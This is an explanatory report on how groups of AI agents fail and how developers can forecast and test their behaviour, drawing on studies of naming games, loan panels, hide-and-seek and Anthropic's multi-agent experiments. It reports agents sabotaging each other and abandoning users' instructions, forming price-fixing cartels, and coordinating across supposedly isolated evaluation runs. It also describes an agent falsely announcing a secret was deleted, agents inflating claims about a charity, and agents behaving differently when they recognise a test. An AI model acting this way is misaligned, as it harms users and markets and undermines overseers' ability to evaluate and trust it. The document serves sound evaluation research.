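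Clear instructions can eliminate some gaps. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day, to use relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above both coordinators. The coordinators had not received these instructions and might have improved too. Still, the result shows that separate agents could do the job and much of their shortfall came from unclear priorities. But the researchers wrote the instructions after studying the group's failures, which a developer who tests only single agents would never see.

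### Stronger models

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue that more capable models make group failures worse. They had four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, decide on 5,760 invented loan applications. In one arrangement, the agents spoke in turn and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 orders. In the other arrangement, the agents judged separately and a fifth model combined their answers.

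Their strongest evidence concerns agents that follow whoever spoke first. Agents built on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while those built on models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1%. But the stronger models might agree because each would have reached the same answer alone, so near-total agreement isn't enough to show that they copied the first speaker.

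The other results, by contrast, favor larger models. The order of speakers changed the small models' approval rate by up to 59 percentage points and the large models' by about 21. (The paper also gives smaller figures, about 28 and 14, but the large models varied less in both cases.) When the agents judged separately, the group built on a 3-billion-parameter model approved about 98% of all applicants, including 95% of those with poor credit. The group built on a 70-billion-parameter model approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit, so it still distinguished between them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the arrangement of agents matters, but not that scale generally makes things worse.

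Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend with capability in how much less safe teams were than single agents. Mythos Preview, the most capable of their five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news recommender, at 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other four. All five were Claude models, so the finding may not extend to other companies' models.

The earlier comparison by Shen and colleagues also had mixed results. Replacing Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 cut the ethics gap from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the recommender, single agents and teams became safer by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. GPT-4.1 showed little gap, but only because its single agents also scored poorly on ethics.

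Opus 4.5 had almost no gap on the sepsis task in the earlier study, but its successor, Opus 4.6, had a gap of 35 points on a version of the task in the later one. Opus 4.1 had a gap of about 15 points in the earlier study and 5 points in the later one. The coders approved one another's work in the earlier study but had no contact in the later one, so the difference may come from how the teams were organised as well as from the models.

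## Predicting group behaviour before the agents run together

A developer who has tested each agent separately could save time and money by calculating what the group will do instead of running it. This sometimes works, but it faces three obstacles. Small differences can grow during learning until they determine the result. Some questions about learning can't be answered by any general method. And adding or replacing a few agents can change the outcome for the whole group.

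### Small differences that grow

A process is chaotic if two almost identical starting points lead to very different paths, even when nothing in it is random. While the gap between the paths is small, it grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\delta_0$ is the gap at the start and $\lambda$ is positive. Suppose it grows tenfold every 100 rounds of learning. A developer who knows the agents' starting policies to one part in a million can forecast about 600 rounds before the error swamps the forecast. Measuring the policies a thousand times more precisely adds only 300 rounds.

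Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied how common chaos is. They generated games with random payoffs, kept the payoffs fixed and let the players learn. Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every action $i$ and chooses that action with probability $x_i$:

$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + u_i, \qquad x_i \propto e^{\beta Q_i}.$$

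Here $u_i$ is the average payoff of the action against what the others are now doing, $\alpha$ is how fast the player forgets, and $\beta$ is how strongly it favours high scores.

Players with short memories settled on a single stable set of policies. When competing players had long memories, their behaviour usually became chaotic, and the probability of a given action could vary by a factor of $10^{20}$ over time. Those with long memories and common interests also settled, but at one of several possible end points. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a short trial could have been misleading.

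The more players there are, the faster they have to forget. For $p$ players with very many actions and unrelated payoffs, learning settles only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, learning settles only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.08 for two players and above 0.25 for ten. At these thresholds, a payoff from ten rounds ago keeps about 42% of its original weight with two players and about 6% with ten. In competitive games, the range of settings where learning is unstable grows roughly with the square root of the number of players, which is why Sanders and colleagues suggest that chaos may be normal in large, complicated games.

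Random payoffs are a poor model of a warehouse, though, because a robot there mostly affects its neighbours. The simulations that support the formula also covered at most five players with four actions each. If the robots share a reward, the result suggests several possible end points rather than chaos.

Agents' average play can be predictable even when their learning is chaotic. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) constructs a game in which learning follows the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model known for the "butterfly effect". The learners' regret still shrinks towards zero, so their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, although nobody can forecast what they will do on a particular distant round.

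### Questions that no procedure can answer

With chaos, better measurements at least extend the forecast. But some questions remain unanswerable even for someone who knows the game and the starting policies exactly, as Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved. They used a standard learning rule, the replicator dynamic:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^{\mathsf T} A x\big].$$

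The matrix $A$ contains the payoffs, and the probability $x_i$ of an action rises when its payoff beats the average.

The proof starts from equations, developed in research on fluids, that can carry out any computation a computer can. Andrade and colleagues translate these equations into the payoffs of a game. A program and its input then determine the starting policies, and learning enters a certain region of policies if and only if the program stops with a particular output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. So no procedure can determine, for every set of starting policies in this game, whether learning will reach the region.

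This matters less to a developer than it might seem. The proof allows the game up to about $10^{17}$ actions, although Andrade and colleagues expect that far fewer would do. It also assumes continuous learning, whereas real training moves in steps. For a stepwise version of the rule, they showed only that it can imitate computations of limited length. They also conclude that no algorithm can decide in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, because that is a special case of the same question. This conclusion needs its own proof, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable.

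Despite the theorem, a developer can simulate the first million steps and look at the result. But the simulation cannot show whether something new would have appeared after it ended.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known early example of behaviour that appeared late in training. Two teams played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward while all of them were out of sight, and the seekers earned one when they could see a hider. Neither team earned anything for using the objects.

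| Training games so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them in place |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

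The researchers had thought locking the ramps would be the last step. At 300 million games, no new strategy had appeared for almost 200 million games, so anyone who stopped training then could reasonably have concluded the same.

Seekers could ride boxes because, from the first game, the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. This came as a surprise because nobody had thought of it, not because of chaos or undecidability. An engineer who had asked what the physics allowed could have found the trick without any training.

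### Tipping points

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs, each picks a name, and both score if the names match. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested groups of 24 copies of a language model on this game, with ten letters as the names. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw only its own last five meetings, and the prompt did not mention a group. With three of the four models, the whole group agreed on one letter by about round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

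Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M in 50.8% of first meetings, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third meeting, it picked M 56.3% of the time. The agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. A test that included short histories would find this bias, which does not appear in first moves.

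Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The whole group switched to that letter only once the share of these agents passed a threshold, which ranged from 2% (about one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups could abandon the weaker letter even without any such agents.

Group size can also change which option a group favours. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely four models were to choose each word in a two-word game, given every possible memory. They used these probabilities to simulate groups that would be too expensive to run directly. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A pilot with four agents would have wrongly predicted the preference of these larger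 groups.

A study published in *Science Advances* in 2026 tested groups of up to 1,000 agents. As Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes it, each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, an agent saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, with no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. All ten models followed the same pattern as a physical model of magnets, and differed only in one number, the "majority force" $F$. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing option A is

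$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \tanh(F m)\big],$$

where $m$ is the share of agents that currently choose A minus the share that choose B.

In a large group, the split stops changing when $m = \tanh(Fm)$. If $F$ is 1 or less, the only solution is $m = 0$, an even split. At $F = 1.1$ the group divides about 75 to 25, and at $F = 2$ about 98 to 2. A model with $F = 0.9$ and one with $F = 1.1$ would look almost the same in a test of single agents, but only a group of agents running the second would form a lasting majority.

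The study's preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), reports that the majority force depends on both the model and the group size, so each model has a size above which its groups no longer agree. Öz gives limits of around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to three newer models in groups of 20 to 500, but finds that the majority force stays about the same or rises slightly as groups grow. The agents in that study chose between opinions instead of meaningless options, which may explain the difference. A developer cannot assume that an effect of group size found with one model and prompt will hold for another.

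### Anthropic's larger experiments

Naming games leave out most of what agents do at work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes more realistic experiments, all with Claude models. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They had identical prompts and a shared forum, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Nobody assigned roles, but the agents built their own tools and began to specialise in different kinds of flaw.

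The group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories where the separate agents had to look, so these totals overstate the group's advantage. Within those directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so they were largely complementary.

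In another experiment, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad. Anthropic tried letting the agents form their own teams, prescribing the teams, and appointing one agent as chief executive, but this made little difference. The choice of model made a large one:

- Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few of these went through. The share that did fell steeply as groups grew from 10 agents to 80.
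- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes through, mainly because each agent kept to its own files.
- Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes.

A developer who had extrapolated from either of the earlier patterns would have been wrong about Sonnet 5.

Two further tests looked at how agents use information from others. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time. In the other test, an agent relied on four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos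 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more trusting would improve results in the first test but worsen them in the second.

The agents with conflicting goals behaved worst. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, disguised their own activity and locked one another out.

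The outcome depended on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already won by force. In several of these runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The 98% figure is a good forecast for the next hundred runs of the same experiment, but nobody can tell from it which runs will fail or how much damage the agents will do before they stop.

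### Identical agents making the same choice

Copies of a model with similar prompts tend to do the same thing at the same time. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. When a group had to create something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents betrayed one another in the same round. When agents shared a system with limited bandwidth, they flooded it with 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

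Similar agents can also collude easily. Between three and eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, sold goods with the same wholesale price. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched prices to the penny through a public list when they didn't. The matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreement, because competing sellers of identical goods also arrive at the same price. Judging whether those agents colluded therefore depends largely on how far their price was above cost.

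The shared branch name is probably not emergent behaviour in the sense used here, because it needs no interaction. A developer could predict it by running one agent 30 times and counting how often the answers match. Component tests usually record how good an agent's answers are, but they also need to record how much the answers vary.

Suppose $n$ agents each choose option A with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. The number that choose A has variance

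$$n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

If each of nine agents chooses an option with probability $p = 0.74$, the number choosing it averages 6.7. The standard deviation of that number is 1.3 if the agents choose independently and 3.9 if they always choose alike.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one remaining job each and one last chance to submit it. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. A had just recovered from a failure, and every agent saw a record of a job succeeding there. Sending at least six jobs to A and at least two to B would have completed eight. When the agents ran GPT-6.1 Sol, all nine chose A, so only six jobs finished.

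The researchers then added a random number to each prompt without explaining it. In one version, all nine agents in a group had the same number, while in the other each had a different number. Across 24 groups, the two versions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together.

| | Requests to A, out of 216 | Jobs completed per group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, same number | 160 | 5.12 |
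| GPT-6.1 Sol, different numbers | 158 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, same number | 142 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers | 144 | 7.25 |

The agents chose A almost equally often in both versions. But Sol agents in groups with a shared number mostly made the same choice. In 17 of the 24 groups, everyone chose A, and in the other seven most agents chose B. A group whose agents always choose alike, and choose A 74% of the time, should complete about $0.74 \times 6 + 0.26 \times 2 \approx 5.0$ jobs. Nine independent agents with the same preference should complete 7.4. Both predictions are close to the observed results.

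The numbers did not help every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A with or without them, and GPT-6 Luna changed only slightly. Telling Haiku and Luna how many agents were competing didn't reliably spread out their choices either, since every agent received the same information. Identical choices are harmless if there is room for everyone. When six jobs were waiting instead of nine, all six could be sent to A and completed.

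### Forecasts that work

The same experiment shows that developers can forecast some group results quite accurately. Ezaki and colleagues measured how often agents chose each server in 11 batches, assumed that the agents chose independently given the prompt, and predicted the number of jobs completed in a twelfth batch. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the predicted averages were off by a mean of 0.056 jobs. However, the method requires the exact prompt, and the rates can change even when the prompt does not. With the same prompt but no record of the successful job, Luna chose server A between 27% and 52% of the time in different rounds of data collection in October 2026.

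Large groups can be easier to predict than small ones, because chance events average out. Flint and colleagues calculated the path of an infinitely large group from the responses of single agents:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_{i,j} x_i x_j\, P_k(i,j).$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting one with memory $j$. In small groups, chance early on can decide which word the group adopts. Above a certain size, every group that agrees picks the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the physics of opinion formation, cites a similar match between a simple mathematical model and the behaviour of groups of language models.

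Equilibrium analysis is less dependable for language models. If the nine agents had known the capacities and the number of competitors, each would have chosen A with probability 0.81 in the equilibrium where all behave alike. Several models instead chose A nearly every time, even though any one agent would have done better by switching to B. The analysis identified the waste but predicted the agents' choices poorly.

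Small pilot runs can help if the developer tries several group sizes and checks whether the result is still changing as the group grows. They can also rank options whose exact scores are hard to predict, as the formula for choosing a team's arrangement did on familiar benchmarks. But a pilot can't reveal a change in behaviour that appears only in groups larger than the largest one tested.

Some group behaviour is easy to predict because it comes from the prompt or from training. When agents in the naming game could use the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, which single agents already overwhelmingly preferred. In 2025, Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected more broadly that the models may recognise the game from their training data and know to repeat a successful choice, and that the game's rules make agreement trivial anyway.

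Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked said it was playing against one opponent, not a population. If agents had simply kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have become stuck on different letters. A memorised strategy also would not explain why a small minority can overturn an established letter.

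The reply makes it unlikely that the models were repeating a known result. Agreement itself is still not very surprising, because the prompt rewards matches and the standard mathematical model of the game also predicts it. The unequal reactions to Q and M are more interesting. The rules favour neither letter, so the difference presumably comes from training, but it affects the group only through the histories that agents build together.

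These methods forecast averages and tendencies, such as how many jobs a group will complete, which word it will probably adopt, or how often a conflict will end in a truce. They cannot forecast the path of a particular run when small accidents decide it. They are weakest at predicting behaviour that has not occurred before, because a developer can measure an agent's responses only in situations that somebody has thought to include. For example, a table of the seekers' responses in hide-and-seek would not have helped unless it included the situation where a seeker is standing on a box.

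## Testing the assembled group

Because forecasts can miss new behaviour, a developer has to run the whole group and watch what it does. A system test runs the group with the agents, tools, permissions and message routes it will have when deployed. The test's value depends on which version of the group the developer runs, what they measure, and how often and for how long they run it.

### Fixing the configuration

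Before the first run, the developer records everything that could affect the result: each agent's model and prompt, the tools and permissions, the contents of any memory, the message routes, and the version of the software that connects the agents. Every run should start from that state. Otherwise, an unnoticed change in the group may alter the results.

Agents with memories make it difficult to compare a group's behavior at different times. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes six agents that ran for two weeks in February 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model memory, tools and message channels. The agents could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so their configuration could change during the study. An upgrade of OpenClaw on February 10 also fixed scheduled tasks that had often failed to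 run. Both changes would spoil a comparison of one week with the next, though they matter little if the aim is to find any failure at all.

The tested version of a model may also differ from the released one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports tests of teams of agents running a pre-release version without its safety classifiers. Anthropic therefore offers the scores as a guide to how the team arrangements compare, not to how well the released model performs.

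### Measuring the group

Besides the task score, the developer needs to know what the group spent, what it damaged and who bore the losses. In the shared-resource benchmark of Paliskara and colleagues, for example, a group could get a good total even if other people's jobs were cancelled.

Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for checking what they did. *Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which a researcher gave a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, and later pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After asking for confirmation, it reset its email set-up, announced that the reset was complete and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone. A tester who read only the announcement would have recorded a success, so testers have to inspect the mailbox, files and database directly.

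A test of the group also needs a single agent for comparison, with the same job and the same total budget. Anthropic limited each member of its Opus 5 teams to a million tokens and included a single agent with ten million. On the web-search test BrowseComp, a team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent, and was 5.9 times as fast as the single agent with ten million tokens. Anthropic calculated the times from token counts at fixed speeds plus the time spent using tools. This keeps busy servers from distorting the comparison, but users may see a different speedup.

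Failures need the same comparison. The Ash mailbox case involved one agent and the people around it, so it is evidence about agents that deal with several people, but not about groups of agents.

### Many small tests and few large ones

Nobody can test every version of a group. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to spread a limited testing budget. It starts from an established method in which engineers write tests while breaking a system into parts, then run the tests in the opposite order while putting the parts together. It adds tests that continue during operation and uses the results in later tests and designs.

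Lanus and colleagues use the example of a group of satellites that watches shipping. A piece of software can go through a huge number of scripted tests because each takes little time. A whole satellite gets fewer tests, in a facility that feeds its sensors simulated inputs. The full constellation gets the fewest, partly because only a few people are qualified to control it. Lanus and colleagues recommend testing every combination of settings for small components, and a selection of combinations as the components are put together. For the full system, where nobody may be able to define correct behaviour in advance, they suggest choosing each new test based on what earlier tests left uncertain.

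This plan cuts testing most at the stage where failures between agents appear. It assumes that the parts already work, and Lanus and colleagues leave open whether results for the parts predict success for the whole. Results from the consultancy and sepsis teams described earlier suggest that, for language models, tests of individual agents often don't predict how the group will do. Language-model teams are also much easier to run in full than satellites, so their developers can do a larger share of their testing on the whole group.

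### 1,024 teams in 16 tests

Suppose a team has a planner, a researcher, a coder, a tester and a reviewer, and any of four models, A to D, can fill each role. That gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible teams. Many failures need only two of the choices, such as a planner that writes instructions a particular coder misreads. There are 10 pairs of roles and 16 pairs of models for each, or 160 two-way combinations. Each test covers 10 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and 16 are enough:

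| Coder, tester, reviewer | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C | Researcher D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner A** | A, A, A | B, C, D | C, D, B | D, B, C |
| **Planner B** | B, B, B | A, D, C | D, C, A | C, A, D |
| **Planner C** | C, C, C | D, A, B | A, B, D | B, D, A |
| **Planner D** | D, D, D | C, B, A | B, A, C | A, C, B |

For any two roles, every pair of models appears in exactly one cell. Engineers call this a covering array, and specifically a pairwise design because it covers all pairs.

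Testing every pair of agents can miss failures that need three. Suppose planner B writes dates with the day first, coder C reads them with the month first, and only reviewer C overlooks the mistake. The table includes each pair of these agents, but never all three together. Planner B and coder C are tested with reviewer D, who catches the error, planner B and reviewer C with coder A, and coder C and reviewer C with planner C. All 16 tests pass, so the team of planner B, coder C and reviewer C goes into use with the fault undetected.

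Larger designs close the gap at a price. The table shows the share of combinations that the smallest complete design of each kind covers.

| Tests | Two roles | Three roles | Four roles | All five roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Studies of ordinary software give some evidence about how many factors to test together. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, summarises the institute's studies, which found that one or two factors cause most failures and that nearly all failures involve six or fewer. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports estimates that pairwise tests can find between 50% and 97% of faults. These figures may not carry over to language models, whose failures can depend on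 a whole conversation.

The pairwise design has another weakness that matters more for AI teams. It includes only one of the four teams that use a single model throughout, the one with A in every role. Any two of the design's 16 tests share exactly one assignment of a model to a role, and two different single-model teams share none, so the design can include at most one such team. Developers often build a team from copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the developer should add the other three teams by hand.

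Language models' behavior also varies randomly from run to run. If a bad pairing causes a failure in 30% of runs, the failure will probably not show up in a single run, and the developer needs nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Running each of the 16 tests nine times takes 144 runs.

Message routes multiply the possibilities again. Five agents have ten possible two-way links, each of which can be on or off. That gives 1,024 arrangements, or about a million when combined with the choice of models. A covering array keeps the number of tests manageable, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Group size is harder to sample, so the largest group tested should, if possible, be at least as big as the group in use.

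Some tests are redundant. Lanus and colleagues point out that swapping two identical satellites repeats the same test. If the five agents had no separate roles, there would be only 56 different teams, few enough to test all of them. But satellites stop being interchangeable once one has learned something or been damaged, and the same is true of agents with separate memories.

### Repeating the runs

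A single run shows only one way a group of agents might behave. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With one run each, Opus 4.8 could have looked worse. Even 12 runs each leave some doubt, because two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 20 runs of each model.

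The runs also have to be independent. In August 2026, as Anderson recounts, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. Some had used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. A trick discovered in one run can spread to the rest, so twenty runs that influence one another can provide much less evidence than twenty isolated ones. Clearing shared storage once may not be enough to keep runs separate. OpenAI cleared a message board that its agents had set up during cybersecurity tests, without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

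### Letting errors build up

Some failures take days to develop. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, began with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight hours a day. They pursue each goal for one to three weeks. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is an outside observer's account of the project. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory, and it summarises the memory when it gets too long. This process tends to keep the agent's conclusions but drop the doubts attached to them.

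In one project, the agents offered a benefits checker to the charity Heifer International and received a polite rejection, probably an automated one. They saved it in memory as "social proof" that the tool was useful, to use in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A one-hour test might have caught the agents' overly positive reading of the email, but not the claim that later developed from it.

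A developer can at least run the group through several rounds of summarising, and continue until the measures stop drifting. New behaviour may still appear after that, as it did after a long quiet period in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. There is little research on this. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 mainly about whether behaviour stays acceptable over time. One reviewer chose the papers, and the count doesn't measure the quality of the research.

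### Four kinds of group test

| Kind of test | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with unfamiliar partners | How training methods compare when agents meet strangers | Covers only the strangers that its designers built |
| Sandbox that copies the deployment | How often this group fails at its intended job | Depends on how close the copy is |
| Live laboratory study | That a failure can happen with real people and working tools | Gives no failure rate |
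| Long simulated society | How errors and habits develop over weeks | Hard to repeat or to compare with a control |

Melting Pot is the best-known benchmark for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) divides each test into a substrate, meaning the map, objects and physical rules, and a background population of agents that the tested group has never encountered. The tested agents can train on the substrate without limit beforehand but cannot learn during the test. For delivery robots, the substrate would be the building and the background population would be another company's robots. Most games have around eight players, and the largest have sixteen.

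*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) typically mixes unfamiliar agents with familiar members of the tested group, which extends cross-play from pairs to populations. The tested agents already know the environment, so a poor result suggests that they have trouble with the unfamiliar agents. A good result is weaker evidence, because the partners they meet after deployment may be unlike any in the benchmark.

A sandbox is more useful to a developer who has a particular job in mind. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote guidance for organisations that control all their own agents. The authors work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and recommend moving from simulation to deployment in stages, with the possible harm increasing gradually. They name six ways for a group to fail:

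- One agent's error spreads through the others.
- Agents lose or misread messages, or get stuck in conversational loops.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same input.
- Agents reinforce a wrong answer instead of judging it independently.
- An agent acts on false assumptions about what the others know or want.
- Each agent pursues a sensible goal, and the joint result is poor.

A developer can design sandbox runs to provoke each of these failures. To test for false agreement, for example, they can plant a confident wrong answer in one agent's report and count how many other agents adopt it. Running the same question without the planted answer shows how many would have made the mistake anyway.

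In *Agents of Chaos*, a live laboratory study, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. They found at least ten significant security breaches. The paper describes eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners and agents that spread unsafe practices to one another. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur, not to measure how often. They gave several people access to each agent, against OpenClaw's security advice, so the cases do not show that a more careful set-up would fail in the same ways.

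Testers should read the agents' messages as well as check the outcome. In one case, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them, but as Kozobarich explains, both relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity and then treated their agreement as confirmation. They would have passed a test that scored only the outcome, although the same reasoning could fail next time.

Emergence World is a simulated society owned by the AI company Emergence. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes more than 40 virtual environments with live news and weather, where agents interact for weeks or months. Some agents committed crimes in the simulation. The researchers think this happened because the agents had time to develop distinct personalities, but the simulated world could also have pushed them towards crime. To test the two explanations separately,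 researchers would need short runs in the same world and long runs in a world where survival was easy. To repeat a run exactly, they would also need to have recorded the live news and weather.

### When the test differs from real use

Many tests use language models to play the customers, patients or targets, because real people are slow and expensive and the agents might harm them. Simulated people may be more patient, consistent or gullible than real ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored high enough at running influence campaigns to fall within a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. A developer can check simulated users by comparing their messages with records of real conversations.

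Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. This is harder to control in a group, because one agent that notices can tell the rest. Testers can search the messages for remarks about being tested, and compare runs with and without obviously artificial details. The search will miss an agent that recognises the test but doesn't mention it. Sometimes the agents know from the start, as in the AI Village, where their prompt includes an explanation of what the Village is.

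Companies with an interest in the results run some of these tests. Emergence sells the platform that it presents as the best way to learn how AI behaves in the real world, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in its own system cards. These interests can affect which results a company publishes and how dramatically it presents them, though they do not make the results false. News coverage can also make results seem more dramatic. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a model that invented supplier bids and ignored refunds in a simulated vending business, though it adds that this does not prove how the model would behave in a live one. Readers can judge a study better when it gives the number of runs and the full logs. Shapira and colleagues, for example, link to the raw logs of the conversation about Ash's mailbox.

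### Tracing a failure to its source

A failed run is most useful if the developer can work out what to change. The fault may lie in one agent, in a link between two agents, or in the protocol, which specifies who does what, in which format, and when the job counts as finished.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 failure modes, under the name MAST. Experts developed the categories by reading records of failed teamwork, and their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The full dataset has 1,642 records from seven programs for building teams of agents, and a language model labelled most of them.

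| Group of failures | Share | Most common failures in the group |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop, disobeying the task description |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, ending too early |

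These labels describe what went wrong in a run, but not always why. Cemri and colleagues note that the same symptom can have several causes. If a fact is missing from the final answer, the agent that found it may not have passed it on, the recipient may have ignored it, or it may have dropped out of the conversation history, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

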